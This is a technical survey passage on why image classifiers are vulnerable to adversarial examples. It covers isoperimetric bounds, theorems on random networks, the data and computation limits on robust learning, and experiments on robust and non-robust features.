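The oldest result of this kind is about areas. If one adds a border of fixed width around a shape in the plane, a disc grows less than any other shape of the same area. This is the isoperimetric inequality, and it has a version for the standard Gaussian distribution, in which every coordinate is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. There, as *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains, the shape that grows least is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Write Φ(t) for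 the probability that a normal variable falls below t. If E has probability Φ(a), then

P(E_η) ≥ Φ(a + η).

If a classifier gets 1 per cent of the distribution wrong, a is −2.33, because Φ(−2.33) is 0.01. Setting η to 2.33 gives Φ(0), or one half, so at least half of all points lie within 2.33 of an error, and at least 99 per cent lie within 4.65. The bound does not depend on the number of dimensions d, but a typical point's length is about √d, which is about 55 in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. For at least half of all points, then, a change of about 4 per cent of the input's length is enough to reach an error.

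The half-space shows why, because the points have a standard deviation of 1 along any single direction, however many other directions there are. A half-space that holds 1 per cent of the points starts 2.33 from the centre, so the half of all points on its side of the centre are within 2.33 of it. The attacker only has to move them in the direction perpendicular to its boundary.

Lowering the error rate helps surprisingly little. The distance that covers half the points rises to 4.75 with one error in a million and to 6.0 with one in a billion.

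### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this on an artificial problem. The classifier has to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a concentric sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. The true label depends only on the distance from the centre, so nobody has to judge whether an altered point still belongs to its class. Their attack was a version of PGD that returned the point to its own sphere after every step.

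A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In 100 dimensions the average distance to an error was about 0.7, and in fewer than 100 the attack found none, though some may have existed.

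Gilmer and colleagues proved that, for the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where p is the accuracy and n the number of dimensions. With 1 per cent errors in 500 dimensions, this limit is 0.10. With one error in ten million, it is about 0.23, not far above the network's average distance of 0.18. They also trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the limit.

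The theorem does not explain why there are any errors at all, but experiments with a simpler network suggest a reason. The network's units square their inputs, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with one coefficient for each of the 500 dimensions. The boundary is perfect if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. The network learned a perfect boundary from unlimited data, but when it was trained on a million points, well over half of the coefficients were out of range. It still made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point's length is usually spread across all the dimensions, so the effects of coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out, but an attacker can choose a direction in which they don't. When the researchers started the network from a perfect boundary and continued training, its average loss kept falling, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000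 steps.

The two spheres can be classified perfectly, so the geometry does not make errors unavoidable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a different method, which links points within a set distance of each other, separates the spheres almost perfectly even under attack. Points on the inner sphere are nearly all about 1.41 apart and link up, while points on the outer sphere are further apart and stay isolated. The spheres do show, however, that even a tiny error rate can put an error near almost every point.

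### Inevitable for which data?

Images are not points on a sphere. If their pixel values run from 0 to 1, they lie in a cube. For this case, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, assume that each class c has a probability density that never exceeds some number U_c, that the classifier gives every point in the cube a label, and that the region it labels c fills at most half of the cube. A random member of class c then either has the wrong label already or lies within L2 distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

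1 − U_c · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

If the class were spread evenly over the cube, U_c would be 1, and at ε = 1 the formula gives more than 99.9 per cent. A change of 1 is small in 3,072 dimensions, where the cube's diagonal is 55. But the result depends heavily on U_c. If the class instead filled a smaller cube with sides of one half, its density would be 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would give no guarantee until ε reached about 18, which means changing a typical pixel value by a third of the brightness range. For the L-infinity norm at the standard budget of 8/255, the formula gives no guarantee even when the class is evenly spread. Shafahi and colleagues point out that some regions of the cube really do grow that slowly under the L-infinity norm, so the weakness is not only in the proof.

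Shafahi and colleagues also proved that higher dimension alone does not make a classifier easier to fool. If each pixel of an MNIST digit is replaced by a b by b block of identical pixels, the L2 change needed to fool the best possible classifier grows by a factor of b, as does the L2 length of the image. Tanay and Griffin had found the same for a linear classifier. Classifiers trained on MNIST images enlarged to 3,136 dimensions were much harder to fool than those trained on CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attributed this to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which are less tightly clustered and so have a lower U_c.

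Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume instead that images come from a smooth generator, a function that turns a vector z of d Gaussian numbers into an image. Moving z by a distance of 1 changes the image by at most L. They apply the Gaussian inequality to z and carry the result over to the images. If no class has more than half of the images, more than 80 per cent of images lie within 2L of an image with a different label. With images scaled to a typical length of √d, this is a small change whenever L is much smaller than √d. The argument also covers transfer, showing that if two classifiers disagree on only a small share of images, most images have a single small change that alters both labels.

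Both theorems count any change of label, including one that a person would agree with. Fawzi and colleagues point out that the theorems apply to human vision as much as to networks, so if small changes cannot fool people, natural images do not come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional. Networks are also far more brittle than their theorem implies. With a generator trained on CIFAR-10, the theorem implies that a change of 10 per cent of an image's length is enough to relabel a quarter of the images. The measured figure was about 0.02 per cent for ordinary networks and 0.2 per cent for an adversarially trained one.

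### How concentrated are real images?

The main objection to this argument is that natural images vary far more in some directions than in others, as in Tanay and Griffin's account of tilted boundaries. For a stretched Gaussian, the distance of 2.33 in the earlier calculation must be multiplied by the largest standard deviation in any direction, so an error region far out along that direction can be a long way from most images.

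To check this on MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues found a half-space that contains 1 per cent of the digits and lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from a digit. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. The network could have been about five times more robust without exceeding the geometric limit.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) turned this check into a general method in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They looked for the region that holds the smallest share of images after being expanded by the budget, among all regions that hold at least a share α before expansion. The share after expansion is the lowest error rate under attack that any classifier with an ordinary error rate of at least α could have. For the L-infinity norm, they covered the dense clusters of images with boxes and used everything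 outside the boxes as the error region. They found the region on training images and measured it on test images. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) repeated the measurement with half-spaces in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. The table gives percentages of test images.

| Images and L-infinity budget | Boxes: region | Boxes: after growth | Half-spaces: region | Half-spaces: after growth |
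|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15 | 7.24 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94 | 18.13 | 5.22 | 6.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.28 | 28.83 | 5.19 | 7.34 |

A search like this can miss the region that grows least, so apart from sampling error the true limits are no stricter than the lowest figures here. Mahloujifar and colleagues also matched α to the error rates of the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 their region grew to 29.21 per cent, while the network's error rate under attack was 52.96 per cent. On MNIST the figures were 8.28 and 10.70 per cent, which suggested that the network was already close to the limit. With half-spaces, however, a region of nearly the same size grows only to 1.75 per cent, so the comparison no longer supports that conclusion. A gap remains on CIFAR-10, where even the most robust network in Bunzel's 2026 ranking gets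 about a quarter of the images wrong under attack.

Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial examples on these image collections. That seems right for concentration of the images alone, but it does not mean that anyone can train the robust classifier. Such a classifier would have to make errors only inside a specially chosen half-space, and both groups say that learning it may be infeasible. There is no reason to expect a trained network's errors to fall in such a region, so *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) limits the search to regions where the labels are uncertain enough.

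Even if a nearby error exists, an attacker may not be able to find it. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives a search that finds one in polynomial time when the data's coordinates are independent and the error rate is not negligible. Photographs do not meet the independence condition, because neighbouring pixels are strongly dependent on each other.

### Networks with random weights

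Another group of theorems is about one fixed input and a network with random weights, like those it has before training, so no assumptions about how images are distributed are needed.

The simplest case is a single linear unit with d random weights, scaled so that the weight vector w has a length of about 1. A random direction is almost at right angles to any given input x, so the score w·x is only about ‖x‖/√d in size. Moving x slightly farther than that along w, in the direction that brings the score toward zero, changes the score's sign and therefore the label. For an input with as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072), this distance is about 1.8 per cent of the input's length.

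Daniely and Shacham extended the result to deep networks in 2020, and Daniely (2025) reviews this and later work in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities on SO(d)*. The 2020 proof covered fully connected networks of fixed depth in which every layer is narrower than the one before. Their units were ReLUs, which output a weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Daniely and Shacham showed that small gradient steps find an adversarial example in these networks at a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. Bartlett and colleagues then extended the result to networks with almost any layer widths, using only one gradient step, and Montanari and Wu removed the width condition altogether.

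Image classifiers are usually convolutional, with layers that apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Daniely's 2025 proof for these networks also uses isoperimetry, but in the space of rotations. Standard random weights have no preferred direction, so the network is as likely to give a certain label to x as to any rotated copy of x. If the activation function is odd, meaning that changing the sign of its input changes the sign of its output, the network gives half of the copies a positive score and the other half a negative score. Each half is large enough that, by isoperimetry, nearly every copy is close to one with the opposite sign, and with high probability x is too.

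The proof is short, but its guarantee is loose for inputs the size of real images. For a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs, it gives a 90 per cent chance that some perturbation of at most about 18 per cent of the input's length changes the label. If a typical pixel value is 0.5, that is nearly three times the standard budget of 8/255. In the convolutional case, d is the number of channels per position instead of the total number of inputs. A colour photograph has three channels, too few for the theorem to give a useful bound. The proof also does not show how to find the adversarial example.

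Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove a smaller distance, on the order of ‖x‖/√N, where N counts every input value, and show that a single gradient step finds the example with probability at least 0.95. This stronger result requires Gaussian weights, a fixed depth, a smooth activation function (smooth versions of ReLU qualify, but ReLU itself does not) and layers whose width does not grow too much from one to the next. Every layer, including the input, must also have at least a constant times log P channels, where P is the number of positions. Because the constants are unspecified, the theorem describes how the distance shrinks as inputs grow but does not give a figure for a particular network.

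Their proof has three steps, and in simplified form the arithmetic is easy to follow:

- The network's score at x is probably no larger in size than some constant a.
- The gradient of the score at x probably has a length of at least some constant C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient probably changes by no more than C/3.

The gradient is therefore at least 2C/3 long throughout that distance. Following it for 2a/C changes the score by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. With pixel values of ordinary size, the length of x grows as √N while 2a/C stays fixed, so the change shrinks relative to x as the input grows. The third step is the hard one because it requires bounding how much a random convolution can stretch a signal. Daniely and Mehalel obtain this bound by splitting the signal into frequencies, which the convolution treats separately.

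That third step also makes the linear explanation a theorem, because it shows that a random network is almost linear over the relevant distance. An untrained network has not fitted any data, so the theorems show that adversarial examples can arise without overfitting, mislabelled images or a badly chosen loss. Tanay and Griffin's conjecture about overfitting therefore cannot be a complete explanation, at least for networks near their initialization.

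The result is harder to extend to trained networks. An untrained network's label for a photograph is arbitrary, so changing it is not a mistake in the ordinary sense. Training raises the score of the correct label, which works against the first step of the proof. It also makes the weights depend on the images, whereas the proofs need weights that are independent of x. Adversarial training finds weights with which a convolutional network keeps the correct label for many images under every perturbation within the standard budget. The network's design therefore does not guarantee an adversarial example this close to every input, and whether such examples remain after training depends on the weights that training selects. Daniely cites proofs for trained networks, but they cover only networks with two layers.

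## Theory: limits set by data, computation and training

People recognise photographs despite small changes to the pixels, so a robust image classifier seems possible. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) list four possible reasons why trained classifiers might still fail: no robust classifier exists for the task, learning one takes too many examples, learning one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The theorems about concentration and smooth generators concern the first reason. Other theorists assume that a robust classifier exists, at least for some tasks, and study what stops training from finding it.

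### Too few examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. An input from class y is yθ plus Gaussian noise, where θ is an unknown d-dimensional vector of length √d and the noise has standard deviation σ = c·d^(1/4) in every coordinate. If the constant c is small enough, a single labelled example (x, y) gives a linear classifier, with weights w = yx, that makes at most 1 per cent errors on inputs without adversarial perturbations.

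Suppose d is 10,000, σ is 5 and every entry of θ is 1 or −1. For a new input from class +1, the score w·x averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so errors are very rare. But the weights are mostly noise, and their absolute values add up to about 40,700. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.25 can lower the score by a quarter of that sum, or about 10,200, which flips about half of the labels. Averaging ten training examples instead of using one removes much of the noise. The sum falls to about 15,000, so the same attack lowers the score by only about 3,800 and almost every label stays correct.

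Schmidt and colleagues prove that this weakness extends beyond linear classifiers. For a fixed budget ε, the number of examples needed for robust classification grows as ε²√d, apart from a logarithmic factor. With fewer examples, every learning algorithm has an expected error rate of nearly one half under attack. The attacker computes the best estimate of θ from the training examples and shifts each class towards the other by that estimate. When examples are few, the estimate is small enough to fit in the budget, and the shifted examples contain no information that separates the classes. The same shift works against every classifier trained on those examples, so adversarial examples transfer between classifiers in this model too.

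The result depends on the type of data. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1, and each example is a noisy copy of its class's pattern. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any change smaller than 1, so one training example is again enough, even under attack. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a fixed rounding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed for robust accuracy. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

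On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified almost all of its training images correctly under attack, but only 47 per cent of test images. It classified about 87 per cent of test images correctly when they were unaltered. On SVHN, a collection of over 600,000 photographs of house numbers, accuracy on unaltered images levelled off with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did. Both results are consistent with a shortage of data, which could not be the main problem if adversarially trained networks failed as often on their training images as on new ones.

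A lack of data helps to explain why adversarial training falls short, but not why ordinary training produces brittle networks, because Szegedy and colleagues found that ordinary networks fail under attack even on their own training images. The extra data for adversarial training need not have labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the error under attack into ordinary errors and changes in the network's prediction caused by the perturbation. Counting these changes requires no correct labels, so training on unlabelled images can reduce them.

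In the Gaussian model, robustness multiplies the amount of data needed by at most about √d, which is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves a related "no free robustness" theorem for a family of tasks in which the sign of one coordinate always gives the label. A learner can easily find a linear classifier that is perfect on unaltered inputs, and a perfectly robust classifier exists for each task, but learning the robust one takes more data.

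### Many weak features against one strong one

In the Gaussian model, enough data gives both accuracy and robustness, but *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which no amount of data gives both. The label y is again +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

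With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51.2 per cent of the time. Their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87 per cent of the time. An accurate classifier will therefore rely on the average. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label moves the mean to −0.03y, which makes the sign of the average wrong 99.87 per cent of the time. A shift of that size barely changes the strong feature, which is 1 or −1. Later papers call the weak features non-robust because they predict the label, but a change within the budget can reverse that correlation.

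The conflict holds for every classifier, not just for averages. After the attack, an input whose strong feature is right looks exactly like an unaltered input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Because the two have opposite labels, a classifier is right on the attacked input only if it is wrong on the unaltered one. Such unaltered inputs make up 5 per cent of the data, so a classifier with an error rate of δ misclassifies at most a fraction δ/0.05 of them. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × δ/0.05, or 19δ. A classifier with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy has at most 19 per cent robust accuracy, while one that uses only the strong feature has 95 per cent ordinary and robust accuracy.

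Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in real images. Adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy with few training images, especially on MNIST, but reduced it with the full datasets. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves that, in simple Gaussian and binary models, more data can widen the gap between adversarially trained and ordinary classifiers before narrowing it.

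Applied to photographs, the model assumes that robust cues alone can't give the highest accuracy. A robust network that matched the best accuracy on unaltered images would refute this assumption. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's ranking doesn't reach that accuracy, but the shortfall could also be due to current training methods.

### Are image classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is a fault of current training methods. They measured the L-infinity distance between the closest images with different labels in datasets including SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes. The figures for these two datasets leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images.

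| Images | Closest test and training image | Closest two training images | Budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

If every two members of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest member is right for every change smaller than r. All the distances in the table exceed 2ε, so such a classifier would make no errors for changes up to ε. Its scores also satisfy a Lipschitz condition, changing by at most 1/r per unit of distance. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict on these images, and they attribute the conflict seen in practice to current training methods.

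The proof uses the distance to every possible member of a class, but a real learner has only a sample. Applied to a sample, the rule becomes nearest-neighbour classification by pixel distance, which misclassifies most CIFAR-10 photographs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect robustness over the whole distribution. As a proof of concept, they also trained neural networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the collections.

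A more basic problem is that wide separation between classes does not guarantee that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the noise in each of the 10,000 weak features has a standard deviation of 1, so two samples from opposite classes almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one of those features. The perturbation budget is only 0.06. A data set drawn from that model would therefore look far better separated than CIFAR-10, even though no accurate and robust classifier exists for it. The measured distances rule out the simplest source of conflict between accuracy and robustness, nearly identical images in different classes, but not the source that Tsipras and colleagues describe. A single pair of clear photographs from different classes less than 2ε apart would count against even this narrower conclusion.

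The training experiments are better evidence for their view. The most robust methods had large gaps between training and test accuracy, with and without attack. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gaps for two of these methods and improved both their ordinary and robust accuracy.

### Too much computation

Bubeck and colleagues doubt that data is the main obstacle. If a robust classifier exists among a finite set of candidates, a learner can try all of them and keep the one with the fewest errors under attack on the training examples. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so 2^d candidates require a number of examples roughly proportional to d. They extend this result to infinite families of data produced by neural-network generators. The search can take exponential time.

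They then construct a task for which there seems to be no practical way to learn a robust classifier. The data look like Gaussian noise except in a hidden subspace, where the two classes are well separated but have nearly the same averages, variances and higher moments as the noise. A learner who knew the subspace could classify robustly. An easily learned linear classifier is accurate on unaltered inputs but fails under small perturbations.

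The proof applies to statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through averages, such as the average loss or gradient over many examples. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, is one such algorithm. These algorithms need exponentially many averages to learn robustly, even if the error in each average is exponentially small. The theorem does not cover nearest-neighbour methods, but Bubeck and colleagues expect them to fail too.

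The hidden subspace was designed to defeat this class of algorithms, and nobody has proved that photographs contain anything like it. An efficient method that reached high robust accuracy on photographs would show that they do not. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from below 50 per cent when Bubeck and colleagues wrote to about 75 per cent in Bunzel's ranking, so any computational barrier for these images must lie higher than the 2018 results suggested.

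### Too few parameters

Bubeck and Sellke's *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) concerns the size of the network. It applies to networks that fit n training examples more closely than the noise in their labels should allow, so they have partly memorised the noise. If a network has p parameters and the inputs have d dimensions and a length of about 1, its output must somewhere change at a rate of at least about

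√(nd/p)

per unit of distance, apart from logarithmic factors. A smooth fit therefore needs p to be about nd. Merely fitting the labels can take only about n parameters, so smoothness costs an extra factor of d.

The proof is a counting argument. By isoperimetry, a fixed function with a rate of change of at most L stays close to its average on nearly all d-dimensional inputs, so its chance of matching n random labels is only about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², which means L must be at least about √(nd/p).

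For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, nd is about 154 million, and for the 60,000 MNIST digits it is about 47 million. Networks with far fewer parameters have reached about 90 per cent robust accuracy on MNIST. The usual explanation is that digits vary in far fewer than 784 directions, so the effective d is smaller, but this makes the predicted size hard to test. The law also assumes that the inputs come from an isoperimetric distribution, or a mixture of such distributions, and that the labels are noisy. It gives a necessary size, not a sufficient one, so it allows networks with many more than nd parameters to be brittle for reasons other than size.

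### The solution that gradient training prefers

Many networks can fit the same training set, but gradient training tends to produce some of them rather than others, a tendency called implicit bias. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, in *Gradient methods provably converge to non-robust networks* (2022), prove that this bias can lead to brittle networks even when a robust one of the same kind exists.

When a ReLU network with one hidden layer continues training after it classifies every training example correctly, the usual losses keep falling as the weights grow. The direction of the weights approaches a solution to a margin problem, in which the goal is to make the scores for the correct labels as high as possible relative to the size of the weights. An example with a high score relative to the weights can still lie close to the decision boundary.

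A linear classifier shows how a small change to an input can undo a decision. Suppose n training inputs are orthogonal and have length √d, and let u be the sum of each input times its label, which is 1 or −1. The classifier with score u·x/d gives each training input a score equal to its label. Moving an input by u/n, in the direction that opposes its label, brings the score to zero because the move changes the contributions of all n training inputs at once. Since u has length √(nd), the move has length √(d/n), which for large n is much smaller than the distance of √(2d) between two training inputs. A ReLU network can tolerate larger changes, on the order of √d, if it has a separate unit for each training input that stays at zero until an input comes close to that training input. However, gradient training converges to networks that a change of about √(d/n) along u can fool.

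The theorem requires training inputs that are nearly perpendicular to each other. *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) points out that this limits it to small data sets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, so they cannot all be nearly perpendicular. Later proofs cover clustered data and data on low-dimensional subspaces, but still only for networks with one hidden layer. If networks fitted to the same images by a procedure without this bias were just as brittle, the bias could not be what makes trained networks brittle. Random networks have nearby adversarial examples even before training, so the bias is at most one cause among several.

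### Is feature compression the root cause?

Gao and colleagues (ICLR 2026) propose a more general explanation. They argue that a trained network uses only a small part of the difference between classes, so an attacker needs to change only that part. They compare the network with an optimal classifier, which gives an input the label of the nearest example in the data. Their explanation is separate from the √d gap between random noise and adversarial change, which Fawzi (2015) proved for linear classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. Gao and colleagues point out that the optimal classifier has such a gap too.

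Their simplest theorem concerns d random Gaussian examples in d dimensions, each in its own class. A linear network must output exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for all the others. The weights for each class must then be perpendicular to the other d − 1 examples, which leaves only one direction. An example has a length of about √d, but its component in that direction is a single normal variable with a size of about 1, so a change of constant size is enough to alter the label. The closest examples are about √(2d) apart, so the optimal classifier tolerates changes of up to half that distance. The ratio of the network's tolerance to the optimal classifier's therefore falls as 1/√d.

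The theorem depends largely on requiring exact outputs. A linear network can also score class i as x_i·x − ‖x_i‖²/2, where x_i is the example of that class. The nearest example's class then always scores highest, so this linear network is the optimal classifier. Accurate classification requires only that the correct class score highest, and the theorem does not show that training would drive the other scores to exactly zero.

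A second theorem is harder to dismiss this way. Its data consist of 2^d inputs of the form x = Az, where A is a random matrix, every entry of z is +1 or −1, and the label is the last entry of z. A linear network that outputs exactly 1 and −1 has to cancel the effect of all the other entries. This again leaves only one direction it can use, and it tolerates only changes of constant size. The optimal classifier tolerates changes on the order of √d, but it has to find the nearest of 2^d points, and no efficient method for doing so is known in general. A network that tolerates less than the optimal classifier may do so because of a computational limit of the kind Bubeck and colleagues describe.

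Gao and colleagues tested this case with d = 12. Of 50 training runs, 20 produced networks that classified every input correctly, and in 18 of those the weights pointed almost exactly in the predicted direction. Those 18 networks tolerated on average 0.36 of the optimal change, against a prediction of 0.33. This ratio follows algebraically once the direction is right, so the main finding is that the networks that classified every input correctly usually learned the predicted weights. One network from a separate set of ten runs also classified every input correctly but did not learn those weights. Its ratio was 0.78 where the theory predicted 0.07, which shows that accuracy on this task does not require the compression.

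For non-linear networks, they use the angle between the gradient of the network's score and the direction from the input to the nearest example of another class. If the gradient has about the same length everywhere, the cosine of this angle approximates the ratio of the network's tolerance to that of the optimal classifier. They get a ratio of about 1/√d by modelling the two directions as independent random vectors, but this assumes that training makes them nearly independent, which is what needs to be explained.

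They checked the account on five MNIST sevens, which they turned into ones by hiding part of the upper stroke. They took half the distance between the two versions as the tolerance of a human eye. The smallest changes an attack found were 0.25 to 0.82 times this tolerance, and more than half of it for four of the digits. The cosines were only 0.22 to 0.33. A second estimate, which includes changes in the gradient's length, came close to the attack's results for four digits. But this estimate is just the difference in score divided by the gradient at the original image, so it would work for any classifier that is nearly linear over that distance.

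The ratios were 0.06 to 0.08 for four ImageNet photographs of English springers compared with the most similar photographs of Afghan hounds. For images of this size 1/√d is about 0.0026 or less, and for MNIST it is 0.036, so neither experiment shows a loss as large as 1/√d. Both baselines are also rough. The attacks may have missed smaller changes, and the optimal classifier's tolerance may be well below half the distance between two photographs of different dogs. Most of that distance comes from pose and background, which a good classifier should ignore, so a small cosine is not necessarily a fault.

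These results do not show that compression is the root cause of fragility. Gao and colleagues show that fragility and a poorly aligned gradient occur together, but this follows almost directly from their definitions when the gradient's length is steady. They do not test whether reducing a network's compression makes it more robust, or explain why training would produce the misalignment for photographs. In their limitations section, they call for more general data, architectures and training methods. A student abstract by the same group has the more cautious title *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026). In a University of Iowa announcement (2026), however, Lu describes fragility as a mathematical consequence of compression and not just of non-robust features in the data.

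Compression also means different things in different studies. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019), which introduced the hypothesis, points to the reduction from 784 pixel values to ten outputs on MNIST, but a robust classifier has to make that reduction too. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey (2026) studies networks with compressible weights and finds that this compressibility conflicts with robustness, even under adversarial training. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson (2025) argues only that vulnerability can be a by-product of storing overlapping features.

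In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) trained networks layer by layer so that images of the same class lay close together and different classes stayed apart. These networks had internal representations with fewer effective dimensions, yet they resisted FGSM and random noise better than ordinary networks. FGSM is a weak attack, so the gain in worst-case robustness may be smaller than it looks. If the gain held up under stronger attacks, it would count against any general claim that compressed representations make networks fragile, but not against the narrower claim about the direction of the gradient.

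## Experiments that relabel or rebuild the training data

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier can be highly accurate only if it relies on many weak features that an attacker can reverse. Their data were synthetic, though, and photographs might not contain such features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for them in CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. They changed the training images or the labels, trained new networks on the result, and tested them on ordinary images. They claimed that networks are vulnerable because they use patterns that predict the label in new images but that a small change can reverse. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favour ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

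### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, their definitions are:

- f is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ, so that f tends to have the same sign as the label;
- f is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if E[ min y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, where the minimum runs over every change δ within the budget;
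- f is a useful, non-robust feature if it is ρ-useful but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0, which means that an attacker can make its average agreement with the label negative.

In the earlier example, the scaled average of the 10,000 weak features has a usefulness of 0.95. Shifting every feature by 0.06 against the label lowers this to −0.95, so the average is useful but non-robust. The same shift lowers the strong feature's usefulness only from 0.9 to 0.84.

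Ilyas and colleagues also analysed two Gaussian classes with opposite means and the same covariance. If the directions are independent, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose one direction has means of ±1 and a variance of 1, while another has means of ±0.03 and a variance of 0.0001. The weights are then 1 and 300. The narrow direction alone gives 99.87 per cent accuracy, but a shift of 0.06 reverses it. In a slightly relaxed version of adversarial training, the learner keeps the same means but replaces each variance v with

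v/2 + c + √(cv + v²/4),

where c grows with the budget while the budget is small. With c = 0.01, the wide direction's variance rises by only 2 per cent, but the narrow one's rises about 110 times, and its weight falls from 300 to 2.7. Tanay and Griffin also blamed directions of low variance, but they thought that tilting the boundary towards one came from overfitting. Here the narrow direction carries most of the information about the label.

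### Images rebuilt from a network's features

To remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues started with an adversarially trained network. They treated the output of its last layer before the class scores, g(x), as the features the network uses. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and changed it by gradient descent, with no limit on the size of the change, until its features were close to g(x). They gave the new image the label of x. The robust network's features then match the label, while anything left of the starting image should be unrelated to the label. As a control, they rebuilt the images in the same way from an ordinary network's features.

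The table shows the percentage of original CIFAR-10 test images that each network classified correctly, unaltered and under attack with two L2 budgets.

| Training | Unaltered | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
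| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

A classifier trained in the ordinary way on images rebuilt using the robust network was fairly robust, which shows that the training data affect robustness. Networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the rebuilt images probably do not simply encode the robust network's weights.

The gain is much smaller under stronger attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with L-infinity attacks in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. At a budget of 3/255, the network trained on the rebuilt images classified 42.2 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 3.7 per cent for an ordinary network. At 8/255, its accuracy was 2.0 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for an adversarially trained network.

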